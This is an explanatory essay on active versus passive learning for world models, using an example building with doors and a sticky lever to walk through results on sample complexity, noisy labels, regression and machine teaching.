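# Do active learners provably beat passive ones at building world models?

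## Kinds of data gathering, and what a world model has to predict

In machine learning, an active learner chooses its own data. It uses what it has seen so far to pick which example to have labelled, which question to ask, which state to visit or which variable to change. A passive learner learns from data it did not choose. Theorists have compared the two since the 1990s, at first on classification, the task of sorting inputs into classes. The comparison now matters for world models, which are learned models that predict how an environment will develop. Engineers can train a world model on recordings or have an agent collect new data, and researchers disagree about whether AI systems should gather data as agents at all.

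Suppose a building has three rooms in a row: a hall, a workshop and a vault. One door separates the hall from the workshop, and another the workshop from the vault. Each door has a lever, within reach from both sides, that opens the door if it is shut and shuts it if it is open. The vault door's lever sticks and works on only seven pulls in ten. At each step a visitor can walk left, walk right, pull the left lever or pull the right lever. Walking into a wall or a shut door, or reaching for a lever that isn't there, changes nothing.

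Suppose a passive learner receives a year's log of the caretaker's actions. The caretaker opens the first door every morning, works in the workshop and shuts the door at night, so the log contains hundreds of pulls of the first lever and none of the second. Another year of the same routine would teach the learner nothing more about the vault.

Curated data are a fixed data set that a person or program other than the learner selects before training. Somebody who knows the building might give the learner what it needs by picking out a few examples of each thing that always happens the same way, and several hundred pulls of the sticky lever.

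An active learner starts in the hall, knowing nothing. It pulls the first lever and walks through the door. It then pulls the second lever twice, and the next door opens only on the second pull. This lever seems to need more testing than the first, so the learner keeps pulling it. To learn about the vault, the learner has to walk there.

### What counts as a world model

The standard formal description of such a place is the finite Markov decision process. *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lee and colleagues, 2021) uses it to compare ways of collecting data. A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment. Here it consists of the visitor's room and the position of each door, so there are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 states. With four actions in each, there are 48 state–action pairs. For every pair, a transition function P(s′ | s, a) gives the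 probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. In the building, 40 pairs have one certain outcome. The other eight have two possible outcomes, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. These eight are pulls of the sticky lever, from either side and with the doors in any of their four combinations of positions.

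A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly with some randomness. The caretaker's routine is the logging policy, meaning the policy followed while the log was recorded. The horizon, H, is the number of steps in an episode before the process resets. The usual definition of a decision process also includes rewards, but a world model doesn't need them.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model as any approximation of the transition function whose probabilities all lie within some error ε of the true ones. Such a model predicts a single step, given the state and the action, and these predictions can be chained to forecast longer sequences. From the workshop with the vault door shut, the plan "pull right, then walk right" reaches the vault with probability 0.7 × 1. The same multiplication works for any policy, including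 one that nobody has ever followed. Errors add up over the steps, so if each predicted distribution is off by at most ε in total variation (the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event), a forecast H steps long can be off by up to H times ε.

Coverage is how well a data set includes the states and actions on which the model will later be used. It matters a great deal here because the definition applies to every state and action, even those rarely or never visited.

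Many weaker things are also called world models. The idea goes back to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that minds reason by running small-scale models of reality. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) now calls the term among the "most overloaded" in AI. The company, which builds such systems, sorts them by output: renderers produce pixels, simulators produce states, and planners produce actions. A planner in this sense is a policy. A simulator that takes actions as input comes closest to the definition above.

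Many video models predict the next frame from earlier frames alone, without taking actions as input. As Zhihui Zhu (2026) points out in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, they implicitly average over whatever behaviour the recordings contain. Suppose that when the caretaker finds the first door shut, he or she pulls the lever nine times in ten and otherwise waits. A good video predictor will predict a 90% chance that the door opens next. The true chance is 100% after a pull and 0% without one, so the 90% reflects how often the caretaker pulls the lever rather than what the lever does. Such a model can still be a useful starting point for training on data that include actions. Where a camera shows only part of the state, a model can predict the next observation from past observations and the chosen action.

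Othello-GPT, a small language model trained on move records of the board game Othello, represents the board position internally. Tracking the state is part of what a world model needs, but Richens and colleagues explicitly distinguish models that only represent the state from those that predict the effects of actions. Zhu adds that standard training on text does not guarantee reliable predictions under unfamiliar interventions or over long interactions.

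### How accurate, and how surely

No finite number of pulls can determine the sticky lever's success rate of 0.7 exactly, so guarantees in this field come with two tolerances. The accuracy ε is the largest error one is willing to accept, and the failure probability δ is the chance that random variation in the data produces a larger one. Estimating the lever's success rate to within ε = 0.05, with δ = 0.05, takes about 320 pulls. Halving ε quadruples that number, while cutting δ tenfold only about doubles it. The sample complexity of a problem is the number of data points needed to meet a given ε and δ.

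ε measures different things in different theorems. In classification, it is usually how much more often the learned rule errs than the best rule in some family. Xiao and colleagues look for a policy whose expected reward falls short of the best by less than ε. This can be much easier than learning a world model, since a good policy may ignore the vault if it holds nothing of value. Tarbouriech, Shekhar and colleagues (2020), in *Active Model Estimation in Markov Decision Processes*, make the accuracy of the model itself the goal. So do Gu, Mitra and Javidi (2026), in *κ-Explorer*, who judge a model by its worst-estimated state–action pair. After T independent samples of a pair, the expected error, summed over next states, is at most c/√T. The constant c is zero where the outcome is certain and grows with the randomness. It is about 0.92 for the sticky lever. An efficient learner therefore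 concentrates its visits on pairs with large c, but it has to discover which pairs those are.

### Levels of access

Theorems about active and passive learners differ mostly in what they allow the learner to do. Roughly from weakest to strongest, the levels are random examples, a fixed design, a teacher who knows the answer, adaptive queries on any input, and action in an environment. A simple problem from *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) shows that this ranking is loose. The learner must locate an unknown threshold between 0 and 1 to within 0.001. Inputs are spread evenly over that range, and each is correctly labeled "no" if it is below the threshold and "yes" if it is at or above it.

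With random examples, the learner knows only that the threshold lies between its highest "no" and its lowest "yes". With n examples that gap is about 1/n wide, so the learner needs on the order of 1,000 examples. In a fixed design, the learner chooses all the inputs before seeing any labels. 499 evenly spaced points are enough, since they leave gaps of 1/500 and a guess in the middle of a gap is off by at most 0.001. With adaptive queries, the learner can use binary search, repeatedly asking for the label of the midpoint and discarding the half that the answer rules out. This takes about ten labels.

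However small ε is, a teacher needs only two examples, one "no" and one "yes", close together on either side of the threshold. But the teacher must already know where the threshold lies and how the learner turns examples into a rule.

Acting in an environment comes last in the list, with a reservation. An agent can create situations that no recording contains, but it can't choose its samples as freely as a querying learner can. Gu and colleagues contrast it with a bandit learner, which repeatedly picks from a set of options and can sample any of them at will. In a Markov decision process, the learner can't jump to the state-action pair it has learned least about. It has to find a policy that leads there, and following that policy changes how often it visits every other pair.

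### Control is one thing, adaptivity another

"Choosing your own data" covers two abilities. Control means deciding which inputs appear in the data, and adaptivity means letting later choices depend on earlier results. In the threshold problem, control helps little. Moving from random examples to the grid cuts the number of examples needed from about 1,000 to 499, while adaptivity cuts it further to about ten.

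The proportions can be quite different in other settings. If the learner in the building could query any of the 48 pairs directly, without walking, and each query returned the exact transition probabilities, it could write down all 48 queries in advance and adaptivity would save nothing. If each query instead returned one random outcome, adaptivity would help again. To reach ε = 0.05 on every pair, a fixed design has to allow about 320 queries for each, or some 15,000 in total, because nobody knows beforehand which lever sticks. An adaptive learner can stop querying a pair after about 60 identical results, since any other outcome with a probability above 0.05 would very likely have turned up by then. It needs about 5,000 queries in all. This threefold reduction is useful but much smaller than the one binary search gives.

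Johnson, Pike-Burke and Rebeschini (2023), in *Sample-Efficiency in Multi-Batch Reinforcement Learning*, study different degrees of adaptivity. Their learner chooses every query itself but must submit the queries in K batches, and it sees results only when a batch is complete. K = 1 is a fixed design, and K equal to the number of queries is full adaptivity. Feedback is noise-free. Finite problems like the building are easy even with K = 1. The hard cases are very large decision processes without a fixed horizon, in which the value of each action is a weighted sum of d known features. For these, Johnson and colleagues proved that if the total number of queries may grow only polynomially in d, the number of batches has to grow at least in proportion to log log d. This growth is extremely slow, but it means that no constant number of batches is always enough, so a single round of feedback does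 not always capture the full benefit of adaptivity. The theorem concerns finding or evaluating policies, not learning the whole transition function.

Data that come from following a policy are harder to classify, because even a policy written in advance reacts to the states it meets. For example, the policy "in the workshop, pull right if the vault door is shut and walk right if it is open" will get past the sticky lever without any learning. Xiao and colleagues nevertheless count such data as passive, which is reasonable because the policy doesn't change in response to what the data reveal. Whoever wrote the policy also had to know which way the vault was.

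### Why an active learner never needs more data

For any ε and δ, the best active learner needs at most as many labels as the best passive learner. Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, observe that an active learner can request the labels of the first n examples, exactly those a passive learner would have received, and then run the passive algorithm on them. Likewise, an active learner in the building can follow the caretaker's routine for a year and end up with an equally good log. The remaining question is how much better active learners can do than passive ones, if at all.

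The argument holds only under three conditions. First, both learners must have the same access. A robot without a key cannot reproduce the log of a caretaker who has one. Second, the active learner's choice must be unrestricted. A safety rule that forbids it to touch levers breaks the argument if the people who made the recordings touched them. Third, the comparison must count only data, not computation. Hanneke and Yang also leave unlabelled examples out of the count. They assume an unlimited supply and expect their own methods to use a very large number of them.

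The argument applies only to the best possible active learner. A particular active algorithm can easily do worse than random sampling if it selects the wrong examples. The argument also does not extend to data chosen by a teacher. An active learner can copy any selection it could have made itself, such as the grid, but it cannot copy the teacher's two examples without knowing where the threshold is, so it needs ten labels on that problem, compared with two for well-curated data.

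For classification, active learning's advantage over passive learning ranges from negligible to exponential, depending on the family of rules and the noise in the labels. Hanneke proved in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* that when no rule in the family is perfect, the leading term in the number of labels needed is always strictly smaller for the best active learner than for any passive one.

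### What there is to save

Data gathering is traditionally measured in labels, which can take a lot of work to collect. ImageNet, a collection of about 15 million labelled images, took 48,940 annotators in 167 countries more than two years. *Interactive Machine Learning* (Yinglun Zhu, 2023) uses this example to explain why anyone would want to use fewer labels. For an agent, the natural unit is the step or the episode. A third measure is computation, and active learners often need more of it even when they need less data, because they have to work out what to ask next. All three can be converted into money, but their prices differ from one project to another.

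Risk is harder to quantify. A robot that explores may break things, and many real situations do not reset for a second try. Xiao and colleagues note that experimenting may be impractical or dangerous in healthcare, education and autonomous driving, so the best option may be a logging policy that the people responsible approve before collection starts. Active learning can also be slower, because the learner has to wait for results before choosing what to try next. Clinical trials treat patients in groups, and doctors revise the allocation only once a whole group's results are in. In the threshold problem, if a label takes a day to come back, the binary search takes ten days, while the grid can go out to 499 annotators at once and take one day.

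## Choosing which examples to have labelled

In the threshold problem, about 1,000 random examples usually bring the learner within 0.001 of the threshold. Suppose it has to succeed 95% of the time, and suppose it takes the lowest "yes" it has seen as its threshold. It fails only if no example fell in the stretch of length 0.001 just above the true threshold. With n random examples this happens with probability 0.999ⁿ, which drops below 0.05 at about n = 3,000. (Guessing the middle of the gap between the highest "no" and the lowest "yes" would halve that number.)

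In pool-based active learning, the learner starts with the same 3,000 inputs without their labels and requests labels one at a time. The threshold can lie in any of 3,001 places among the sorted inputs, and each label halves the number of places left, so binary search finds the right one with twelve labels. The learner can then fill in the other 2,988 labels, so it finds the same rule as the passive learner would have, with the same guarantee.

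For an error ε of one in a million, the passive learner needs 3 million labels and the active learner needs 22. The passive count grows like 1/ε and the active count like log(1/ε). *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) uses this as its standard example of an exponential improvement. In a world model, such a threshold could be the force at which a jammed door gives way, but few problems favour active learning this much.

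### Asking only where the rules disagree

Binary search needs inputs that lie in order along a line. In 1994 David Cohn, Les Atlas and Richard Ladner published a method that works for any family of rules, provided that one rule in the family is exactly right and the labels contain no errors. The learner keeps track of the version space, which is the set of rules that agree with every label so far, and looks at unlabelled examples one after another. If all the rules in the version space give an example the same label, that label must be correct, because the true rule is one of them, so the learner doesn't ask for it. If they disagree, the learner asks for the label and removes the rules that got it wrong.

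The learner can do this without listing the survivors. It can look for a rule that fits all the labels so far plus a "yes" on the new example, then for one that fits them plus a "no". If it finds both, it asks for the example's label.

With thresholds, the surviving candidates are those between the highest "no" and the lowest "yes", so the learner asks only about examples that land in that gap. The i-th example lands there with probability about 2/i, because it must be closer to the true threshold than every earlier example on its side. Over 3,000 examples, this adds up to about 16 labels if the threshold is near the middle, compared with 12 for binary search. The learner therefore gets nearly all of the reduction in labels by skipping useless questions, without searching for the best one.

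How well the method does on other families depends on how fast the region of disagreement shrinks, which is measured by the disagreement coefficient, usually written θ. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (Sharma, 2026) defines it using all the rules that differ from the true one on at most a fraction r of inputs. For each r, the paper takes the probability that some two of these rules disagree on a random input and divides it by r. The coefficient is the largest value of this ratio for any r above ε. For thresholds on evenly spread inputs, the rules within r of the truth are those whose thresholds lie within r of the true threshold. They disagree on a stretch of length 2r, so θ = 2.

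The label count follows from this. Let d be the VC dimension of the family, the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible combination (1 for thresholds, 2 for intervals, 3 for straight lines dividing a plane). After n examples, the surviving rules all have error of at most about d/n, ignoring logarithmic factors. The next example therefore falls in the region of disagreement with probability at most about θd/n, and summing over n gives about θ·d·log n labels. The saving is exponential if θ is a small constant, but the bound guarantees no saving if θ is as large as 1/ε.

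### Where the gain vanishes

Suppose that pressing one stretch of a long wall opens a hatch, and pressing anywhere else does nothing. The learner has to find an interval, where the answer is "yes" between two unknown points and "no" outside them. Sanjoy Dasgupta showed in 2005 that in the worst case an active learner does essentially no better on this problem than a passive one. Hanneke and Yang treat this finding as the start of the search for conditions under which active learning helps.

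To sketch the proof, let ε be 0.001 and divide the wall into 500 sections, each covering 0.002 of its length. At most one of them opens the hatch. Missing a working section would give an error of 0.002, which is more than ε, so the learner has to find it if it exists. A failed press rules out only the section pressed, so the learner may have to press nearly all of them, whatever order it chooses. Random presses would need about 1,500 tries to hit a given section with 95% probability. Choosing where to press therefore reduces the number of presses by a factor of about three, however small ε becomes.

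Nearly all the difficulty lies in finding the first "yes", so active learning saves many labels when the interval is wide. If a tenth of the wall opens the hatch, about 30 random presses will find a "yes" with 95% probability, and two binary searches of at most 13 labels each then locate the ends. That takes fewer than 60 labels, while a passive learner needs about 4,700. The disagreement coefficient of an interval of width w is 1/w or 4, whichever is larger, so it correctly predicts a big saving for wide intervals and none for very narrow ones.

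This also explains why the negative result is compatible with a strong positive one. In *Activized Learning* (2012), Hanneke proved that without noise, any passive learning method for a family of finite VC dimension can be converted into an active one that needs strictly fewer labels asymptotically, for every nontrivial true rule and every distribution of inputs. For an interval of fixed width, the active learner gains this advantage once ε is below a threshold that depends on the width. But the learner doesn't know the width, and in Dasgupta's worst case the width shrinks along with ε. A learner that has seen only "no" labels may already have an accurate rule, but can't be sure of it.

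Hanneke and Yang's star number shows which families allow a worst-case guarantee. It is the largest number of inputs for which the family contains a central rule and, for each input, another rule that differs from the central one on that input and none of the others. Thresholds have star number 2, because if the central threshold lies between two inputs, moving it down past one or up past the other changes a single label. Intervals have an infinite star number, because the central rule can be "no everywhere" and each other rule can be a tiny interval around one input. For infinite families without noise, a pool-based learner needs on the order of log(1/ε) labels if the star number is finite, and at least on the order of 1/ε if it is infinite. Hanneke and Yang also found that, under the worst distribution of inputs, almost every earlier measure of difficulty, including the disagreement coefficient,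 equals the star number.

Most families that people want to use seem to fall on the wrong side of that divide, even straight lines in a plane. If the inputs lie on a circle, then for each input some line separates it from all the others, so 500 points on a circle pose the same problem as the 500 sections of wall. Unlike in the wall example, though, a learner that can invent inputs doesn't have to check every point. Far from the circle, the "yes" side of the line takes up nearly half of all directions, so if the learner makes three queries far enough out and 120 degrees apart, at least one is sure to land on that side. Binary search can then trace the line. Wang and Dughmi's worst-case results for the three families are as follows.

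| Family | Random examples | Labels chosen from a pool | Invented queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | 1/ε | log(1/ε) | log(1/ε) |
| Intervals | 1/ε | 1/ε | 1/ε |
| Straight lines in a plane | 1/ε | 1/ε | log(1/ε) |

Nobody has yet worked out exactly which families benefit from invented queries. Wang and Dughmi conjecture that invented queries help exactly when the learner can always find queries that eliminate a fixed share of the remaining possibilities, whatever the answer. Invented queries can also be impractical, because an invented input may make no sense to the person who has to label it.

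A very large pool can replace invented queries, because it will contain something close to any query the learner would invent. Sharma proved that for flat boundaries through the origin, in any number of dimensions, a learner with an unlimited pool needs only a logarithmic number of labels. This requires that the inputs don't concentrate on any plane through the origin and that, for every direction, they cover either that direction or its opposite. But in three or more dimensions, for any pool size fixed in advance, some such distribution forces the learner back to 1/ε labels.

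The pool of unlabelled examples needed can be impractically large. For flat boundaries that need not pass through the origin, with normally distributed inputs in n dimensions, Sharma quotes an earlier lower bound of about n/(ε log m) labels from a pool of m examples. The bound becomes small only when log m is comparable to 1/ε, which at ε = 0.01 means a pool of around 10⁴³. Photographs are easy to collect from the internet, but an agent in a building has to walk somewhere to get each unlabelled example.

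### Noisy labels

One wrong label ruins the method of Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, because the method then discards the true rule permanently. Often no true rule exists, and the best rule in the family errs at some rate β. In this case, called the agnostic setting, the learner must find a rule with an error rate of at most β + ε. *Activized Learning* credits the first real progress on this problem to A², an algorithm that Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford presented in 2006. Algorithms of this kind discard a rule only when it does worse than another on the data by more than chance would explain.

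Noise limits how far an active learner can reduce the number of labels it needs. Suppose β is 0.05 and the labels are reliable on 90% of inputs. On the other 10% they are nearly coin flips, with a slight lean towards "yes" or "no" that the learner has to identify. The best rule is wrong about half the time on those inputs, which accounts for its 5% error. If the lean is 50.5 to 49.5, choosing the wrong side adds 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 to the error. Even an active learner needs about 27,000 labels from the noisy region to identify the lean with 95% confidence. A passive learner needs about 270,000 labels, because only one random example in ten comes from that region.

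In general, the number of labels needed in this example grows like β²/ε² for a learner that can choose examples from the noisy region and like β/ε² for one that can't. Arguments of this type go back to Matti Kääriäinen in 2006. They show that active learning loses its exponential savings under arbitrary noise once ε is well below β, so the threshold problem, which took twelve labels without noise, now takes many thousands.

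In the coin example, the learner knew where the noisy region was. Until recently, the general guarantees for learners that have to find it themselves included the disagreement coefficient θ as an extra factor, giving roughly θ·β²/ε². For the hard families, θ at the scale of the noise can be as large as 1/β. The bound is then β/ε², the same as for passive learning.

Hanneke's 2025 theorem removes this factor from the leading term, which dominates as ε shrinks, for every family of finite VC dimension. For passive learning, *On Agnostic PAC Learning in the Small Error Regime* bounds the excess error after m random labels by a term on the order of √(β(d + log(1/δ))/m), plus smaller terms. Setting this bound to ε and solving for m gives a leading term of β(d + log(1/δ))/ε² labels, up to a constant. The active learner's leading term is smaller by a factor of β, which makes it β²(d + log(1/δ))/ε²,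 also up to a constant.

For intervals with β = 0.05, ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, d + log(1/δ) is about 5, so the passive formula gives 250,000 labels and the active one 12,500. The omitted constants could change either figure several times over, so the factor of 20 is only a rough guide (in the coin example the ratio was 10). It is still odd that intervals gain more from choosing when the labels are noisy, since choosing gained almost nothing without noise. Noise makes the problem much harder for both learners, but the active learner can avoid some of the added difficulty.

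The method works by finding regions where the labels are noisy or the family fits badly. Suppose two rules both have close to the lowest possible error but disagree on 8% of inputs. Wherever they disagree, exactly one of them is wrong, so each must be wrong on about half of that region. If each rule's total error is near 5%, the region can cover at most about 10% of inputs. The learner sets such regions aside and uses its labels there. *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) describes Hanneke's method as adaptively isolating regions of high variance, and uses a similar idea to improve passive learning.

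Their paper concerns a milder kind of noise, in which labels may be almost random for inputs near the boundary between "yes" and "no", but such inputs are rare. Hanneke and Yang had shown earlier that active learning always needs fewer labels than passive learning under this noise, except at extreme settings of it. When the noise is strong, all families of the same VC dimension need roughly the same number of labels. The star number matters only when the noise is weak, so the large gap between thresholds and intervals appears only when the data are nearly clean.

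The leading term in the 2025 theorem dominates only when ε is small. Because noise-free problems are a special case of noisy ones, the bound for intervals must also include a term on the order of 1/ε for the labels used to search along the wall. The term β²/ε² exceeds 1/ε only when ε is below β², which is 0.0025 here. At a more realistic tolerance of ε = 0.01, the leading term for intervals is about 125 labels and the search adds something on the order of 100. The "lower-order" part can therefore be about half the total, and the saving is well short of twentyfold.

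Letting the learner invent its own queries doesn't remove the need to search either. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) studies flat boundaries with normally distributed inputs, where the rarer of the two classes has probability p. Its algorithm may query any point, and it reaches an error within a constant factor of the best using about min(1/p, 1/ε) queries plus a term that depends on ε only through logarithms. Without noise, a learner could avoid the first term by asking about points very far out. With arbitrary noise those answers are useless, because almost no real inputs lie that far out, so the labels there can all be wrong without noticeably raising β. The paper shows that the first term is then unavoidable.

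The method behind Hanneke's theorem is also hard to compute, because it has to search for pairs of near-best rules that disagree widely. Even finding the best flat boundary for noisy data is computationally hard in general, and nobody can run such a search exactly for a large neural network. Yinglun Zhu avoids part of the problem by letting the learner abstain. If the penalty for answering "don't know" is slightly smaller than the expected penalty for a coin flip, the learner no longer has to work out which label is more likely in a region split 50.5 to 49.5. With this change, Zhu obtained an efficient algorithm that saves exponentially on labels without assuming low noise, and extended the result to neural networks.

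A world model has less need to abstain, because it predicts probabilities. In that noisy region, "about 50%" is already correct to within 0.01, and the 27,000 labels were all used to decide a question the model doesn't need to settle. *Near-Polynomially Competitive Active Logistic Regression* (2025) studies learners that predict probabilities and gives an example in which choosing examples is exponentially better than drawing them at random. The probability of a "yes" climbs from near 0 to near 1 at an unknown place on a long line, as it might for a lever that works more reliably the harder one pulls it. Random examples mostly land on the flat parts. An active learner finds the climb by binary search, asking several times at each midpoint to average out the noise, and then needs only a constant number of further labels to fit the climb's shape.

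Even in a deterministic environment, a model family can be too simple to fit exactly, and the learner then gains nothing by asking the same question twice. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026) leaves active learning in this setting as an open problem but suggests that its advantage over passive learning may be significant. Forty of the building's 48 state–action pairs are deterministic, so the answer matters for world models.

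### Predicting a quantity

Many predictions in a world model are numbers, such as a position or a speed. Rui Castro, Rebecca Willett and Robert Nowak compared active and passive learners on such problems in *Faster Rates in Regression via Active Learning* (2005). Their active learner chooses n points at which to measure an unknown function, with some random error in each measurement. The score is the average squared error of the learner's estimate over the whole domain.

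For functions that are smooth everywhere, choosing the points does not improve the rate at which the error shrinks. With d input variables and smoothness α (roughly, the number of derivatives the function has), the best achievable error after n measurements shrinks like n^(−2α/(2α+d)) for both active and passive learners. In two dimensions with α = 2, this is n^(−2/3). The function may have a gentle bump anywhere, and measurements in one place give little information about bumps elsewhere, so the learner has to average out the noise over the whole domain. No method of choosing points does this better than an even grid fixed in advance by more than a constant factor.

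Active learners can need far fewer measurements than passive ones when the function is constant on each side of a sharp boundary. Suppose a learner has to predict the height of a ball a few seconds after it is pushed on a table, given the direction and speed of the push. The ball will be either on the table or on the floor, and a curve in the two-dimensional space of pushes separates the two outcomes. If a passive learner spreads n pushes evenly, it has one push for each cell of 1/n of the total area, and the curve passes through about √n of these cells. The learner can't tell where in each cell the curve runs, so its error is about √n × 1/n = n^(−1/2). An active learner uses some of its pushes to find the curve roughly, then concentrates the rest near it, and can repeat this at finer scales. Its error approaches n^(−1), up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring those factors and constants, an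 error of 0.01 takes 10,000 passive measurements or 100 active ones.

Most physical environments mix smooth behaviour with abrupt changes. A ball's stopping point on the table varies smoothly with the push, until the push is hard enough to send it over the edge. If the smooth part has α = 2, both passive and active learners need about 1,000 measurements of it for an error of 0.01. The passive learner's total is about 10,000, nearly all because of the edge. The active learner needs far fewer measurements for the edge, so its total is only about 1,000. If the smooth part were rougher, with α = 1, it alone would need 10,000 measurements, and choosing them would hardly change the total. This suggests that an agent should spread its trials fairly evenly over the smooth regions and choose them adaptively near contacts, edges and switches.

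The amount of data needed also depends on the number of inputs. With d inputs and a sharp boundary, Castro, Willett and Nowak's error rates after n measurements are n^(−1/d) for passive learners and n^(−1/(d−1)) for active ones. To reach an error of 0.01, the active learner needs a hundredth of the data in any dimension, but with ten inputs that is still 10¹⁸ measurements instead of 10²⁰. Neither learner can succeed at this scale unless the boundary has a simpler structure, such as depending on only two or three of the ten inputs.

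The active learner's first, coarse pass also has to detect that a boundary exists. The edge of a table is long, so scattered pushes will reveal it. A small hole in the middle of the table is harder to find, like the hidden stretch of wall. The smaller the hole, the more pushes it takes to find, and an active learner needs about as many as a passive one.

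## Examples chosen by a teacher or fixed in advance

Someone who already knows where the hole in the table or the working stretch of wall is can point it out with a handful of examples. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, worked out how many examples such a teacher needs. A teaching set for a rule is a set of labelled examples that fits this rule and no other in the family. The teaching dimension of a family C is the size of the smallest teaching set for its hardest rule:

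TD(C) = max over rules c in C of min { |T| : c is the only rule in C that fits T }

On the wall with its 500 sections, a threshold takes two examples, the last "no" and the first "yes". An interval takes four, the two sections at its ends and the section just outside each. Goldman and Kearns proved that a box in d dimensions takes 2 + 2d examples: two opposite corners marked "yes" and, for each of these corners, d neighbouring points marked "no". Fewer are not enough in general, because any of the box's 2d faces might lie one step further out, and a single "no" can rule this out for only one face. With ten inputs, that makes 22 examples.

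These counts hold only when the line is divided into separate sections. On a continuous line, any finite set of examples leaves a gap in which the threshold could lie. *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension* (2015) notes that in some infinite families of VC dimension 1, no rule has a finite teaching set. For thresholds, a finite set is enough if a small error is allowed.

The definition requires every learner that fits the examples to end up with the right rule. Goldman and Kearns wanted to prevent the teacher and the learner from using a code. Without this requirement, the two could number the rules beforehand and agree that an example from section 137 means "rule 137", whatever its label.

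### Proving that nothing is there

Now suppose the wall may have no working section. To teach that none works, the teacher has to show all 500 sections failing, since any section left out might be the one that opens the hatch. *Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching* (2019) gives the same count for any number of sections m, because m − 1 "no" examples always leave one section that might work.

A teacher can save an active learner nearly all the presses it needs to find a hatch in the wall. If there is no hatch, the learner has to prove that, and a teacher can't shorten the proof. Goldman and Kearns observed that a learner able to identify every rule in a family by queries needs, in the worst case, at least as many queries as the family's teaching dimension, because the queries that identify a rule, together with their answers, form a teaching set for it.

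A little prior knowledge can greatly reduce the number of examples a teacher needs. If everybody knows that exactly one section works, the teacher needs one example, the "yes", instead of 500. The active learner saves only one press, because after 499 failures it can infer that the last section works. Goldman and Kearns proved more generally that whenever a family of N rules has teaching dimension N − 1, the largest value possible, removing one particular rule lowers it to 1.

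Assumptions built into the learner can have the same effect. Goldman and Kearns compare their measure with an earlier one by Natarajan, in which the learner always adopts the most specific rule that fits the examples, the one that answers "yes" least often. Such a learner needs two examples for an interval and none for the empty wall. It is right about the empty wall only because the teacher would have shown it a hatch if there were one. A learner can't assume the same of a recording. The caretaker's log contains no pulls of the vault lever, but a learner would be wrong to conclude from this that the lever does nothing.

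### How few examples a standard learner needs

Learning algorithms used in practice have built-in preferences. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (2015) criticises the classic theory for assuming a learner that keeps every rule consistent with its data, when a real one picks a single rule. In *Data Selection for ERMs* (2025), Hanneke, Moran and colleagues ask how well a fixed algorithm can do if somebody trains it on only the best n of N labelled examples.

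The max-margin classifier places a flat boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. If some flat boundary separates the whole data set in d dimensions, then d + 1 well-chosen examples are enough for the classifier to label all N correctly. In a plane, three examples are enough even if N is a million. With only d examples, the error can be as high as one half, and the same is true of any algorithm whose flat boundary shifts continuously as the examples move.

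The 500 points on a circle are a hard case for an active learner that can query only those points, but a teacher who knows the labels can teach the max-margin classifier all of them with three examples. If one point is a "yes", the teacher can find it immediately and show it with its two neighbours. If all 500 are "no", three points are still enough because the teacher knows what the algorithm does when it has seen only "no". A teacher facing an unknown consistent learner would have to show all 500 in that case.

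Hanneke and colleagues obtained similar results for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of d inputs. If the selector may also give the chosen examples different weights, training on 2d of them is as accurate as training on the full data set, so with ten inputs, 20 examples can replace a million. With only d examples, the best guarantee is a squared error within a factor of d + 1 of the optimum, and with fewer there is no guarantee.

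Even random outcomes can be compressed in this way. Suppose 700 of 1,000 recorded pulls of the sticky lever worked. A learner that simply takes the average will get exactly 0.7 from seven successes and three failures, but would need about 320 random pulls to be reasonably sure of coming within 0.05. For averages in general, Hanneke and colleagues proved that the best n numbers give a squared error at most 2n/(2n − 1) times that of the true mean, so using ten numbers increases the error by at most about 5%. However, the learner gets the estimate without the evidence for it. If it took the ten pulls for random ones, it could conclude only that the success rate is probably between 0.4 and 0.9.

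These small numbers depend on a well-behaved algorithm. Hanneke and colleagues also considered the worst algorithm that minimises its error on the examples it receives, and found that the result again depends on the star number. If the star number is finite, some fixed number of selected examples brings the excess error to zero. If it is infinite but the VC dimension is finite, as with intervals, the excess error after n selected examples is between about 1/n and (log n)/n, which is still lower than the 1/√n for random examples. If the VC dimension is infinite, selecting examples gives no guarantee about the excess error.

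The exact counts apply to linear models and convex losses, which have no misleading local minima. Large neural networks are nonlinear and have non-convex losses, so the evidence for selecting their data, for example by filtering web text and images, comes mainly from experiments.

### What the curator has to know

A small sufficient data set often exists, so the best curated data can beat the best active learner by a wide margin. But Hanneke and colleagues let the selector see all N labels before choosing any examples, and Goldman and Kearns's teacher knows the rule from the start. Somebody had to get that information first, for example by finding out which of the 500 points was the "yes".

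A curator who starts with the same knowledge and access as an active learner has to collect labels before selecting from them, and the active learner could collect the same ones. Curation therefore can't require fewer labels in total than the best active learning. The argument for curated data is circular as an account of how anyone first learns how an environment works. It is a good argument when the knowledge already exists, for example in the architect's drawings, or when many learners can use the labels that one of them collected. One robot could explore the building and pass a short selection of its experience to a hundred others.

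Finding the fewest examples to teach a rule is also computationally hard, even for a teacher who knows everything. Each example rules out some of the wrong rules, and the teacher wants the smallest set that rules out all of them. Goldman and Kearns showed that this is the set-cover problem, which is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known or expected to solve every case exactly. A greedy teacher, who always picks the example that eliminates the most remaining wrong rules, finds a set within a logarithmic factor of the smallest.

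Most real curators know only part of the answer. If a curator knows only that a threshold lies between 0.70 and 0.71, examples at those two points narrow the learner's search to that range, and the learner needs three more labels to come within 0.001 of the threshold. That makes five labels instead of ten. But an active learner that was told the range would need only the last three, so a learner that chooses its own data can also use a curator's partial knowledge as a hint.

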